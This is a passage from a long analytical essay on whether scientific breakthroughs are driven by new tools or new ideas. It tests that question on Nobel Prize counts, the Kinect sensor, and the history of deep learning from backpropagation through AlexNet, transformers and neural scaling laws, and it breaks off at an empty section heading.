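Even when a tool was necessary, the lack of something else may have delayed the discovery. Watson and Crick, for example, needed the correct shapes of the bases as well as X-ray diffraction. To explain why a discovery happened when it did, we have to know which requirement was missing until then, and a list of tools used in successful work doesn't show that.

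Krauss's list contains only successes, so without a comparison group it can't show how often new tools lead nowhere, or how often ordinary research uses them. Counts in two large citation databases, Web of Science and Scopus, suggest that papers about methods make up 30 to 50 per cent of publications at every citation level, from the most cited 1 per cent to the least cited. Presenting a method is different from making a discovery with a new one. But if little-cited papers are about as likely as highly cited ones to concern methods, a focus on methods can't explain why some papers are cited more.

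### How soon discoveries follow tools

Krauss also writes, in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), that major discoveries in the nineteenth century came on average 30 years after the tool that made them possible. The gap fell to 21 years in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 years in the second half, and most recently 6 years. The careers website AcademicJobs, summarising his research, reports that 51 per cent of the discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. These short gaps seem to suggest that scientists were waiting for the tools.

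But short gaps can also arise by chance. Suppose new tools appeared at random, once every N years on average, and discoveries had nothing to do with them. Anyone who looked back from a discovery to the most recent tool would still find an average gap of N years, and the share of discoveries within t years of a new tool would be

1 − e^(−t/N)

With an average gap of 6 years, 49 per cent of discoveries would come within four years of a new tool, close to the 51 per cent in the summary. The match is only rough, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same years. The match also doesn't show that the discoveries were unrelated to the tools, since Krauss considered only tools that the discoverers had used. But the gap could have fallen from 30 years to 6 simply because scientists now invent tools five times as often.

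The gap between a tool and a discovery also depends on which tool one picks. LIGO needed both lasers and its improved detectors to detect gravitational waves. The detection came in the year the improved detectors started work, but about 55 years after the first laser. A researcher who always picks the newest tool will therefore find shorter gaps than one who picks the most fundamental tool.

A missing idea can also delay a tool. Krauss lists the ten methods and instruments that led to the most Nobel discoveries, and most of them cost under $1,000 to develop in today's money. One is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short pieces of DNA attach to mark where copying starts, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Each round can double the amount, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).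 Kary Mullis developed the method in the 1980s and said it required little more than a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat. Biochemists had isolated an enzyme that copies DNA in the 1950s, so for most of the time before PCR, the missing piece was the idea of repeating the copying.

X-ray diffraction has a similar history. Physicists had known about X-rays since 1895, and crystals and photographic plates were easy to buy. In 1912 Max von Laue realised that a crystal might scatter X-rays into a pattern. Dyson's example of a tool that transformed biology therefore started as an idea about how to use existing equipment. Krauss explains new tools as the result of inventors running into the limits of older ones. This fits both stories, but each still required a new idea.

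### Who makes the discovery

When many people have the same tool, the tool can't explain who makes the discovery. According to the AcademicJobs summary, 28 per cent of the Nobel discoveries Krauss studied were themselves tools, 25 per cent were made using a tool the discoverers had made, and 47 per cent using a tool somebody else had made. So about two-thirds of the discoveries that were not themselves tools relied on someone else's tool, which other scientists could often have obtained too.

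*Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that discoverers reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. The paper uses these cases to support the role of tools, arguing that luck mattered less than it seems because other researchers could have found the same thing with the same tool. One example is the first planet found around another star like the sun. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz used a new spectrograph to measure how the star 51 Pegasi moves back and forth as the planet circles it.

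Other astronomers could have found it. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been making similar measurements in California for years. They soon confirmed the planet and then found two more in data they had already collected. They had expected large planets to resemble Jupiter, which takes 12 years to circle the sun, but the new planet circled its star in just over four days. Otto Struve had pointed out in 1952 that planets might orbit this close to their stars, but few astronomers had paid attention. Schindler adds that many astronomers first attributed the signal to pulsations of the star or to star spots. Better spectrographs explain why astronomers found such planets in the 1990s and not the 1950s, but to explain why Mayor and Queloz succeeded before Marcy and Butler, we have to look at what each team expected and how quickly it analysed its data.

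### Counting prizes for methods and theories

Dyson's tally of about twenty tool-driven revolutions and seven idea-driven ones is a claim about frequency. Researchers who count Nobel Prizes don't choose the list themselves, although they still have to classify the awards. Greenwald (2012), in *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, used the Nobel Foundation's press releases to classify the science awards from 1991 to 2011. He counted a prize divided between two distinct contributions as two awards, and found 63 for method and 14 for theory.

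| Field | Awards for method | Awards for theory | Method awards that relied on existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | About 11 |

Awards for method therefore outnumber awards for theory by more than four to one, an even larger margin than Dyson's. But Greenwald's category of method awards is very broad. Only eight of its 20 physics awards have citations for a technique or a device, such as Georges Charpak's particle detectors or the light sensor now used in digital cameras. The other 12 are mostly for something that physicists found or made, such as the tau lepton, graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe. If only techniques and devices count as tools, tools and theories have eight awards each.

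A few of these cases could go either way. Riccardo Giacconi's citation mentions sources of X-rays in space, but he won largely for building the instruments that found them. Greenwald coded Charles Kao's work on optical fibres as theory, because Kao had calculated how far light could travel through very pure glass, though the result was a technology. Greenwald also split the 1998 chemistry prize, coding Walter Kohn's simpler way to describe the electrons in a molecule as theory and John Pople's ways of computing what molecules do as method, though chemists now often use both men's work in a single program.

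Krauss's coding shows how much the definition matters. He classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries (28 per cent) as methods, compared with Greenwald's 82 per cent. Greenwald's awards cover a shorter period, but most of the difference probably comes from how he treated discoveries made *with* a method.

The last column of the table casts doubt on the timing claim. In more than half of the medicine awards for method, the winners relied on methods that already existed, so something other than the invention of the method must have come last, perhaps a good question or a suitable animal to study. But in physics, Greenwald judged that 17 of the 20 used new methods. Physicists may depend more on new equipment than medical researchers do, but they are also more likely to build their own.

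Wells (2026), in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics*, sorts the prizes instead by how the winning work changed the set of all theories that fit the current evidence. He argues that physicists earn major prizes by adding theories to this set, ruling some out, or showing how theories are connected. A new instrument counts as an "enabling move" because it makes later changes possible. On this view, the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating matters because it changed which theories of the universe were acceptable. Greenwald put the same discovery under method because astronomers made it by measuring exploding stars. Both classifications fit the facts, since Greenwald classifies what the winners did and Wells classifies what changed as a result.

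The prizes are also an uneven sample. Alfred Nobel's will specified discoveries, inventions and improvements, and did not mention theories. Schindler notes that the physics prizes were heavily biased against theory until the First World War. Einstein received the 1921 prize especially for his law of the photoelectric effect, and the citation did not mention relativity. There is no prize for geology, so the theory that continents move is missing. Darwin's theory of evolution is also missing, because he died before the prizes began. Counts of Nobel Prizes therefore probably understate how often ideas started revolutions.

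Counts of discoveries also can't show how often revolutions replace earlier science. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss reports that scientists have abandoned only about 1 per cent of more than 750 major discoveries, and no major method or field. He takes this as evidence that science accumulates rather than going through Kuhn's revolutions. But today's textbooks and lists of prizes mostly leave out what scientists have rejected. A modern list of discoveries, for example, credits Priestley with oxygen and omits phlogiston. The finding about methods is more convincing, since chemists kept the balance and the gas jar when they gave up phlogiston. It suggests that new tools usually add to what scientists can do, as in Hacking's revolutions that replace nothing.

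### A cheap sensor as an experiment

All of these counts start with successes and look backwards. A better way to find out what a tool causes is to start with the tool and compare people who could suddenly use it with similar people for whom little changed. Microsoft accidentally made such a comparison possible in November 2010, when it released the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console that cost about $150 and measured the distance to each part of a scene. Within days, hobbyists had written free software that let ordinary computers read the sensor. Until then, researchers who wanted a camera that measured depth had often paid thousands of dollars.

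This timing is useful because Microsoft designed the Kinect for gamers, so its price fell for reasons that had little to do with the state of research. Normally a tool may become cheap because many researchers already want it, and then it is hard to tell whether the tool or the growing interest produced the new work.

Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis, in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020), studied what happened to publications in computer science and electrical engineering. Studies of this kind compare two changes:

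effect = change for people the tool affects − change for the comparison group

In an invented example, if the first group goes from 10 papers a year to 16 and the comparison group goes from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 papers a year. Subtracting the comparison group's increase removes the growth that would have happened anyway, as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

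Furman and Teodoridis found that after the Kinect arrived, researchers produced more and moved to more varied topics, further from their earlier work. This was true of people who already studied motion sensing and of those who didn't, but the effect was stronger for the newcomers. An earlier study by Teodoridis, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), found that the Kinect's arrival also changed who worked with whom.

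These results support a modest version of the timing claim. Once the sensor was cheap, many researchers must have had questions they could pursue with it, or quickly thought of some. The results also support part of the claim about effects, because the tool changed which topics people chose as well as how much they published. They do not show that the tool was necessary, since specialists were studying motion before the Kinect existed. We also can't infer from them how often tools start revolutions, because Furman and Teodoridis studied one device over a few years and measured papers and topics. A researcher who used the Kinect to follow a patient's movements could publish on a new subject without changing any theory of how people move.

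## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012: which ingredient was missing

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Within a year or two, most researchers in computer vision had replaced their own methods with neural networks. But the procedure that trained AlexNet had been well known since 1986, so the case suits the timing test, in which we check whether an idea or a tool arrived last.

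### Which ingredients are ideas and which are tools

Most of the ingredients are easy to sort into tools and ideas, except for ideas that later turn into tools. In 1986, researchers who wanted to train a network with several layers had to work out the gradient and write the program themselves. Software libraries such as PyTorch now work out the gradient of almost any network automatically. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that such libraries made graphics chips and large datasets much more useful for *deep learning*, the training of networks with many layers.

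A trained network can also become a tool. Someone with only a few thousand medical scans can start training from a network that already detects edges and textures in ordinary photographs, instead of from random numbers.

Tools can also depend on ideas. A collection of a million photographs is a tool, but somebody first has to think that a program will learn things from a million that it won't learn from ten thousand. For the timing test, an idea dates from when someone proposed it, and a tool from when researchers could get it.

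### From backpropagation to AlexNet

Gradient descent requires the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. *Backpropagation* finds these rates by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Take a toy network that multiplies an input of 1 by a weight a, multiplies the result by a second weight b, and should output 5. If a is 2 and b is 3, the output is 6 and the loss is (6 − 5)² = 1. As the output rises, the loss rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. Multiplying backwards from there gives

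rate for b = 2 × a × 1 = 4

rate for a = 2 × b × 1 = 6

Both lines reuse the 2 from the output. In a large network, this reuse lets backpropagation find all the rates with the computation needed for a few runs of the network. Nudging each weight separately to see what happened would take one run for every weight.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. According to the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning*, Paul Werbos analysed it in his doctoral thesis in 1974, but it became popular only when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* in 1986.

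In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network was *convolutional*, which means that it scanned the whole image with the same small pattern detectors, such as one for vertical strokes, and so didn't need separate parameters for every position. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 images in three days on a workstation. It misread 5 per cent of new digits.

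Even so, most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the 1990s, because extra layers usually brought little improvement. Many preferred support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. Hinton recalls in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that support vector machines required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

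Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet in 2009. It grew to more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, labelled by people working through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Most earlier labelled sets had only tens of thousands of images. Few researchers took much notice at first. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". An annual contest began in 2010, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

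Meanwhile, a few groups had begun training neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips draw video game images by doing many simple calculations at once, and the multiplications in a neural network can be done the same way. In 2009 two graduate students working with Hinton used GPUs to train a network that recognised speech sounds with an error rate of 23.0 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best earlier system. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland trained a network that misclassified only 0.35 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits. They used ordinary backpropagation, a large network without convolution, many distorted copies of the training images, and a GPU.

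Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers and 60 million parameters, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, making 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs.

The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15 million photographs. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest photographs gave an error rate of 16.4 per cent, and a single such network had a rate of 18.2 per cent. So one network trained on the same photographs as its rivals would still have won by 8 percentage points.

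AlexNet also used several recent techniques, including *rectified linear units*, which output the larger of 0 and the sum of their inputs. Older units passed this sum through an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, where the gradient is close to zero and learning is slow. In a test on small images, a network with rectified linear units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with the older units.

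Other techniques dealt with *overfitting*, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. They also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

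### Applying the timing test

In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gave four reasons for the long delay. He wrote that in 1986 labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow, and that researchers chose bad starting values for the parameters and used the wrong kind of unit. Data and computers are tools, while the choices of starting values and unit are ideas, so his list supports both the tool-driven and the idea-driven explanation.

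| Ingredient | Kind | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Idea | 1986 at the latest |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | Idea | 1989 |
| GPUs that researchers could program in an ordinary language | Tool | 2007 |
| ImageNet | Tool | 2009 |
| Better starting values and rectified units for deep networks | Idea | About 2010 |
| Dropout | Idea | 2012 |

Dropout was the last ingredient to arrive, but that alone does not make AlexNet idea-driven, because the rule applies only to ingredients that nobody could do without. The much deeper networks that won the contest in 2015 did not use dropout, although they relied on other new techniques instead.

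Suppose LeCun had known about dropout and rectified units in 1989. AlexNet took nearly six days to train in 2012, so it would have taken about 16 years on a computer a thousand times slower and about 16,000 years on one a million times slower. Hinton's estimates of the shortfall in computing speed span this range. He said "thousands of times" in the 2012 lecture and "millions" in 2015. Even on the lower estimate, nobody would have finished the experiment in the 1980s.

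Cireşan set a record by running old ideas on GPUs, which suggests that LeCun could have made a lot of progress with GPUs and ImageNet, even with only the ideas of 1989. Rectified units and dropout each take only a few lines of code, so someone with fast computers could have tested them in days.

That person would still have had to think of them, and experts did not know what was wrong. In older slides on a University of Toronto page, Hinton complained that backpropagation needs labelled data, when almost all data is unlabelled. AlexNet later succeeded with labelled data alone. But slow computers probably delayed the ideas too, because a mistaken diagnosis lasts longer when each experiment takes months. Tools were the main limit on when the breakthrough came.

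### Running the 1989 network again

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested part of this thought experiment in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). He rebuilt LeCun's digit reader, using shrunken versions of similar images from a later collection because the originals seem to be lost. He then improved it with newer methods while keeping the amount of data and the size of the network the same. He also tried about seven times as much data.

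| Version | Digits misread out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| LeCun's result in 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern loss | 87 |
| And a modern form of gradient descent | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| And dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| The 1989 methods with seven times the data | 54 |
| All the modern methods with seven times the data | 24 |

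Modern methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent, and extra data alone cut them by about a third. LeCun could therefore have made large gains on this task without any new tools, although the modern methods needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost 12 days on his workstation.

Karpathy then tried a few more recent techniques, but they didn't help much, and he concluded that further large gains would require a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. Some techniques are useful only at a larger scale. When he changed just the units in the 1989 network to rectified ones, the results hardly improved, whereas in AlexNet those units made training several times faster. A researcher in 1989 who tried them on a small network might reasonably have dropped them. So the timing of the ideas depended partly on when the tools became available, as may also have been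 true of Einstein and his clocks.

The experiment probably overstates what ideas could have done in 1989, because Karpathy knew which ones to try. Researchers had spent 33 years learning that, much of it on faster computers. Reading digits is also easy compared with recognising a thousand kinds of object, and no training method would let a network with 10,000 parameters do what AlexNet did. His comparison with extra data also understates the effect of tools, since ImageNet's contest supplied about 165 times as many images as LeCun had, and the images were much larger.

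The re-run also gives a rough check on Hinton's estimates. The copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times as fast as the original. Karpathy thought a GPU and larger batches of images could make it another hundred times faster. The speedup from ordinary progress in processors therefore fits Hinton's "thousands", and using a GPU would bring it much closer to his "millions".

### The hardware lottery

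*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) defines a hardware lottery as a case where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker thinks neural networks are the clearest example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence and has to keep fetching numbers from memory, which makes it slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Companies built special computers for AI in the 1980s, but mostly for programs that follow logical rules. The favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logical rules. Chips for neural networks were expensive to develop and had no mass market.

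Gamers paid for the development of the GPU. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. As with the Kinect, the low price came from demand among gamers rather than researchers, so the chips probably revived interest in neural networks, rather than the reverse.

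The case supports Hooker's claim that hardware affects when an idea succeeds, but gives less support to the idea that merit mattered little. AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on the same photographs. And if neural networks needed thousands of times more computing power than anyone had in 1995, support vector machines were the better choice for getting results that year. Showing that neural networks won by luck would require running the rival methods on chips that suited them as well as GPUs suited neural networks. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

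Researchers also have some influence over whether their ideas fit the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they help to design chips and write algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available. Krizhevsky and his colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. Gamers had made GPUs cheap, but it took skilled work to make AlexNet run on them. Each of the team's GPUs had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between two and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. They also wrote and published very fast code for convolution.

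### Whether benchmarks were the decisive tool

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks had also prepared the field for AlexNet. Early AI researchers had many competing theories and no agreed way to compare them, and in the 1980s disappointed funders cut their support. The American government then steered the field towards tasks on which progress could be measured. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, a modern benchmark also keeps separate data for training and testing and ranks the results in public. A method can rank first even if nobody understands why it works.

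Contests that ranked entries by error rate helped neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Hinton and his co-authors recall that, around the time of AlexNet, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Contest organisers had no such reason to reject an entry. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

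In computer vision, the two sides accepted the same test before they knew who would win, whereas Kuhn thought that people on different sides of a revolution disagree about what counts as a good solution. Sharing a test made the field a little like Galison's trading zones, because researchers could agree on how to score results while disagreeing about how computer vision should work.

A benchmark can also favour a method by accident. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that the best method often depends on which test people use. That is unlikely to explain AlexNet's win, since its lead was so large. On a harder test with 10,184 categories, a slightly deeper version also had an error rate of 40.9 per cent, against 60.9 per cent for earlier methods.

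But benchmarks were not the missing ingredient. Researchers had used them widely since the late 1980s, and neural networks had long done well on handwritten digits without winning over most of the field. ImageNet's photographs made it possible to train AlexNet, and its contest made the result hard to dismiss. Without the contest, the network would have been just as accurate, but its makers would have needed longer to convince their colleagues. Under the timing rule, the photographs were one of the tools that researchers had been waiting for, and the contest shortened the lag.

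Koch and Peterson go further and write that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computing. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, and describe AlexNet as basically the kind of network LeCun had been developing for years. Some of AlexNet's new techniques had small effects. Balancing the activity of neighbouring units lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a new way of summarising nearby units lowered it by 0.3.

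Other techniques mattered more than such figures suggest, because they made a network of that size possible. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older units. If computers double in speed every two years, a method that trains six times as fast gives the same speedup as about five years of progress in hardware. They also wrote that without the shifted and mirrored photographs they would have had to use much smaller networks.

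The tools also don't explain why the Toronto group won. Every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million photographs, and teams from Tokyo, Oxford and elsewhere could have bought the same GPUs for about $500 each. The Toronto team also had the newer techniques, its own fast code and confidence in neural networks. Koch and Peterson are right that no single idea in AlexNet compares with Lavoisier's theory of burning, but several small ideas together determined who succeeded first.

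AlexNet also fits Dyson's definition of a tool-driven revolution, which requires new facts that need explaining. Many researchers expected a network with many more parameters than labelled examples to memorise them and fail on new photographs. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues still called it "very surprising" that such a simple approach works so well with large datasets and enough computing power.

### Whether neural networks replaced earlier methods

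In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges, corners and textures, most of which researchers quickly abandoned. Other parts of AI changed in a similar way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's finding that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods faded from AI research after about 2014. These methods scored lower on the tests that mattered for publication, but nobody had shown that they were wrong in the way that Lavoisier's followers thought phlogiston was wrong.

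In science as a whole, the change looks more like an emplacement revolution, which adds a new way of working and leaves the old ones in use. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that publications using deep learning have grown faster than overall research output since 2015 in every broad area of science. The use of linear and logistic regression, which estimate how an outcome depends on a few measured quantities, has stagnated or grown more slowly than research as a whole. But logistic regression is still firmly established in medicine. It can estimate how much a single factor, such as smoking, raises the risk of a disease, which a network with millions of parameters does not readily do.

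Some older methods are also still used inside the new ones. For example, AlexNet's last layer uses a form of logistic regression to turn the previous layers' output into probabilities for the 1,000 categories.

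## Transformers, scaling and reasoning models: tools and ideas since 2017

AlexNet's last layer produced its probabilities with a function called *softmax*. This function is also used for a second purpose in the *transformer*, the network design that most large language models now use. A language model is a network trained to predict the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. We can judge the transformer and its successors by timing and effect, as we judged AlexNet.

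### The transformer

Around 2014, neural networks for translation were usually *recurrent*, which means that they read a sentence one word at a time and updated an internal state after each word:

state after word t = f(state after word t − 1, word t)

In the basic version, the final state had to hold the whole sentence, and long sentences were translated badly. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the network look back at the original sentence before producing each new word. The network gave every original word a relevance score, used softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took a weighted average. This method, called *attention*, raised the network's English-to-French BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 when it was trained on sentences of up to 50 words. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on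 a scale from 0 to 100.

The network was still recurrent, though, and recurrence suits graphics chips badly. However many multiplications a GPU can do at once, it can't start on the state after word 50 until it has the state after word 49. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, each token gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value, and the network combines them for all tokens together:

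attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Suppose one token's query matches the keys of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token's new representation is the average of the three values with those weights. A GPU can do this for every token in a sentence at once.

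The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other. When each token is represented by 512 numbers, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer for a sequence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as much as a recurrent layer for a sequence of 5,000.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours and their larger one in three and a half days, on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The table gives their results for English-to-German translation. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions are averaged.

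| System | BLEU | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller transformer beat the best earlier ensemble with about one twenty-third of the compute, so researchers had probably not been waiting for faster chips. At the GPU speeds Vaswani and colleagues assumed, eight K40s, which went on sale in 2013, would have trained the smaller model in about 31 hours. Bahdanau and colleagues had trained each of their networks for about five days. The 4.5 million sentence pairs used to train the transformer had been available since 2014.

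The ideas behind the transformer came later. It used two techniques that make deep networks easier to train, residual connections (2015) and layer normalisation (2016). In 2016, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* did without recurrence on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and described the method as "trivially parallelizable". Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on that model, then proposed replacing recurrence with attention in translation. By the timing rule, the transformer is therefore idea-driven.

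But here, as perhaps with Einstein and his clocks, the idea depended partly on the tool. Vaswani and colleagues give the sequential steps of recurrent networks as a main reason for dropping them. They also preferred multiplying queries by keys to an older way of scoring relevance because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. They also wanted to make long-range patterns easier to learn, which attention does by linking distant words directly. Still, someone with only ordinary processors would have had much less reason to design a transformer. Its designers had made it to suit the chips, so it didn't simply win Hooker's hardware lottery.

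The transformer fits neither of Dyson's definitions well. It didn't explain anything about language that had puzzled people, and a better translation score is hardly a new phenomenon. It had a larger effect when researchers used it as a tool.

### Scaling and GPT-3

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happens to a transformer's loss as it grows. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the *embedding* parameters that turn tokens into numbers. When there was plenty of data, the loss followed a simple curve:

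L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar *power laws*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, held for data and compute. The shape of the network made little difference to the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40.

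Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that predicted these numbers. They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are like, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" behind them. They were in a similar position to the engineers before Carnot, who had reliably measured how much work steam engines did per bushel of coal but could not explain the results.

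A few months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, extended the curve for compute by two orders of magnitude and found that it still held, with at most a slight departure. Their largest model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its design was almost the same as that of its predecessor GPT-2, so most of the difference was size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

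C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 14,000 times the compute of the larger 2017 transformer. OpenAI used a cluster of V100 GPUs that Microsoft provided. AlexNet's two gaming GPUs, running at their full rated speed, would have needed more than 3,000 years.

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, an ability called *few-shot learning*. In one test, which involves supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76 per cent right without examples and 86 per cent with them, compared with 68 per cent for the best earlier system. The same examples made the smallest model in the series almost 20 percentage points worse, so an experimenter who had only small models would have concluded that examples hurt performance.

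GPT-3 fits Dyson's definition of a tool-driven revolution better than anything else in machine learning. This much larger instrument revealed a phenomenon that smaller ones had not, and nobody could explain it. Brown and colleagues left open whether the network learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one from its training.

### How measurements corrected the scaling laws

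Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. They advised researchers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They fitted the loss with three terms:

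L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. For Gopher, a model from Google's AI company DeepMind with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, their fit puts the second term at 0.05 and the third at 0.25, so the shortage of text added much more loss than the shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The second term rose to 0.08 and the third fell to 0.16, and Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge.

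Part of the earlier mistake came from a routine setting, the schedule for the size of training steps. Steps usually get smaller as training goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a run measured partway through its schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ends there, which made short training on less text seem less useful than it is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's group excluded embedding parameters from its counts while Hoffmann's group included them, and these parameters make up a large share of a small network. As in the nitric oxide test, a standard procedure contained an unnoticed assumption, and further experiments revealed it without any new theory.

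Explanations have come much later, and they conflict. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. Their own theory concerns how far back a network can usefully look. The connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. In a collection of P tokens, random noise hides any connection weaker than about 1/√P, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/2β). If β were 1, for instance, four times as much text would double that distance. The uncertainty that remains about the next token falls as n^−γ, and combining the two gives

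data exponent = γ ÷ 2β

Both numbers can be estimated from the text, though estimating γ also requires a trained network. The formula closely matched the results of training on simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles, though both collections are tiny by current standards.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent is always about one-third, because softmax slows learning in a particular way as predictions become confident. On this account, the text affects the size of the loss but not how fast it falls. They point out that the exponent for data in Hoffmann's experiments was 0.28, and 0.37 when others refitted the results. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax inside attention layers.

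The obvious test is to train the same network on very different kinds of text and see whether the exponent changes. The existing evidence doesn't show whether it would, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied networks short of data, while Liu and Gore consider training in which the network sees each text about once. Until someone runs this test, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is right to treat a scaling law as a "local empirical model" that may fail outside the measured range. The break in tools came around 2020, and the break in theory, if this is one, came six years later. Galison calls this staggering of breaks intercalation.

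### The case against calling scaling tool-driven

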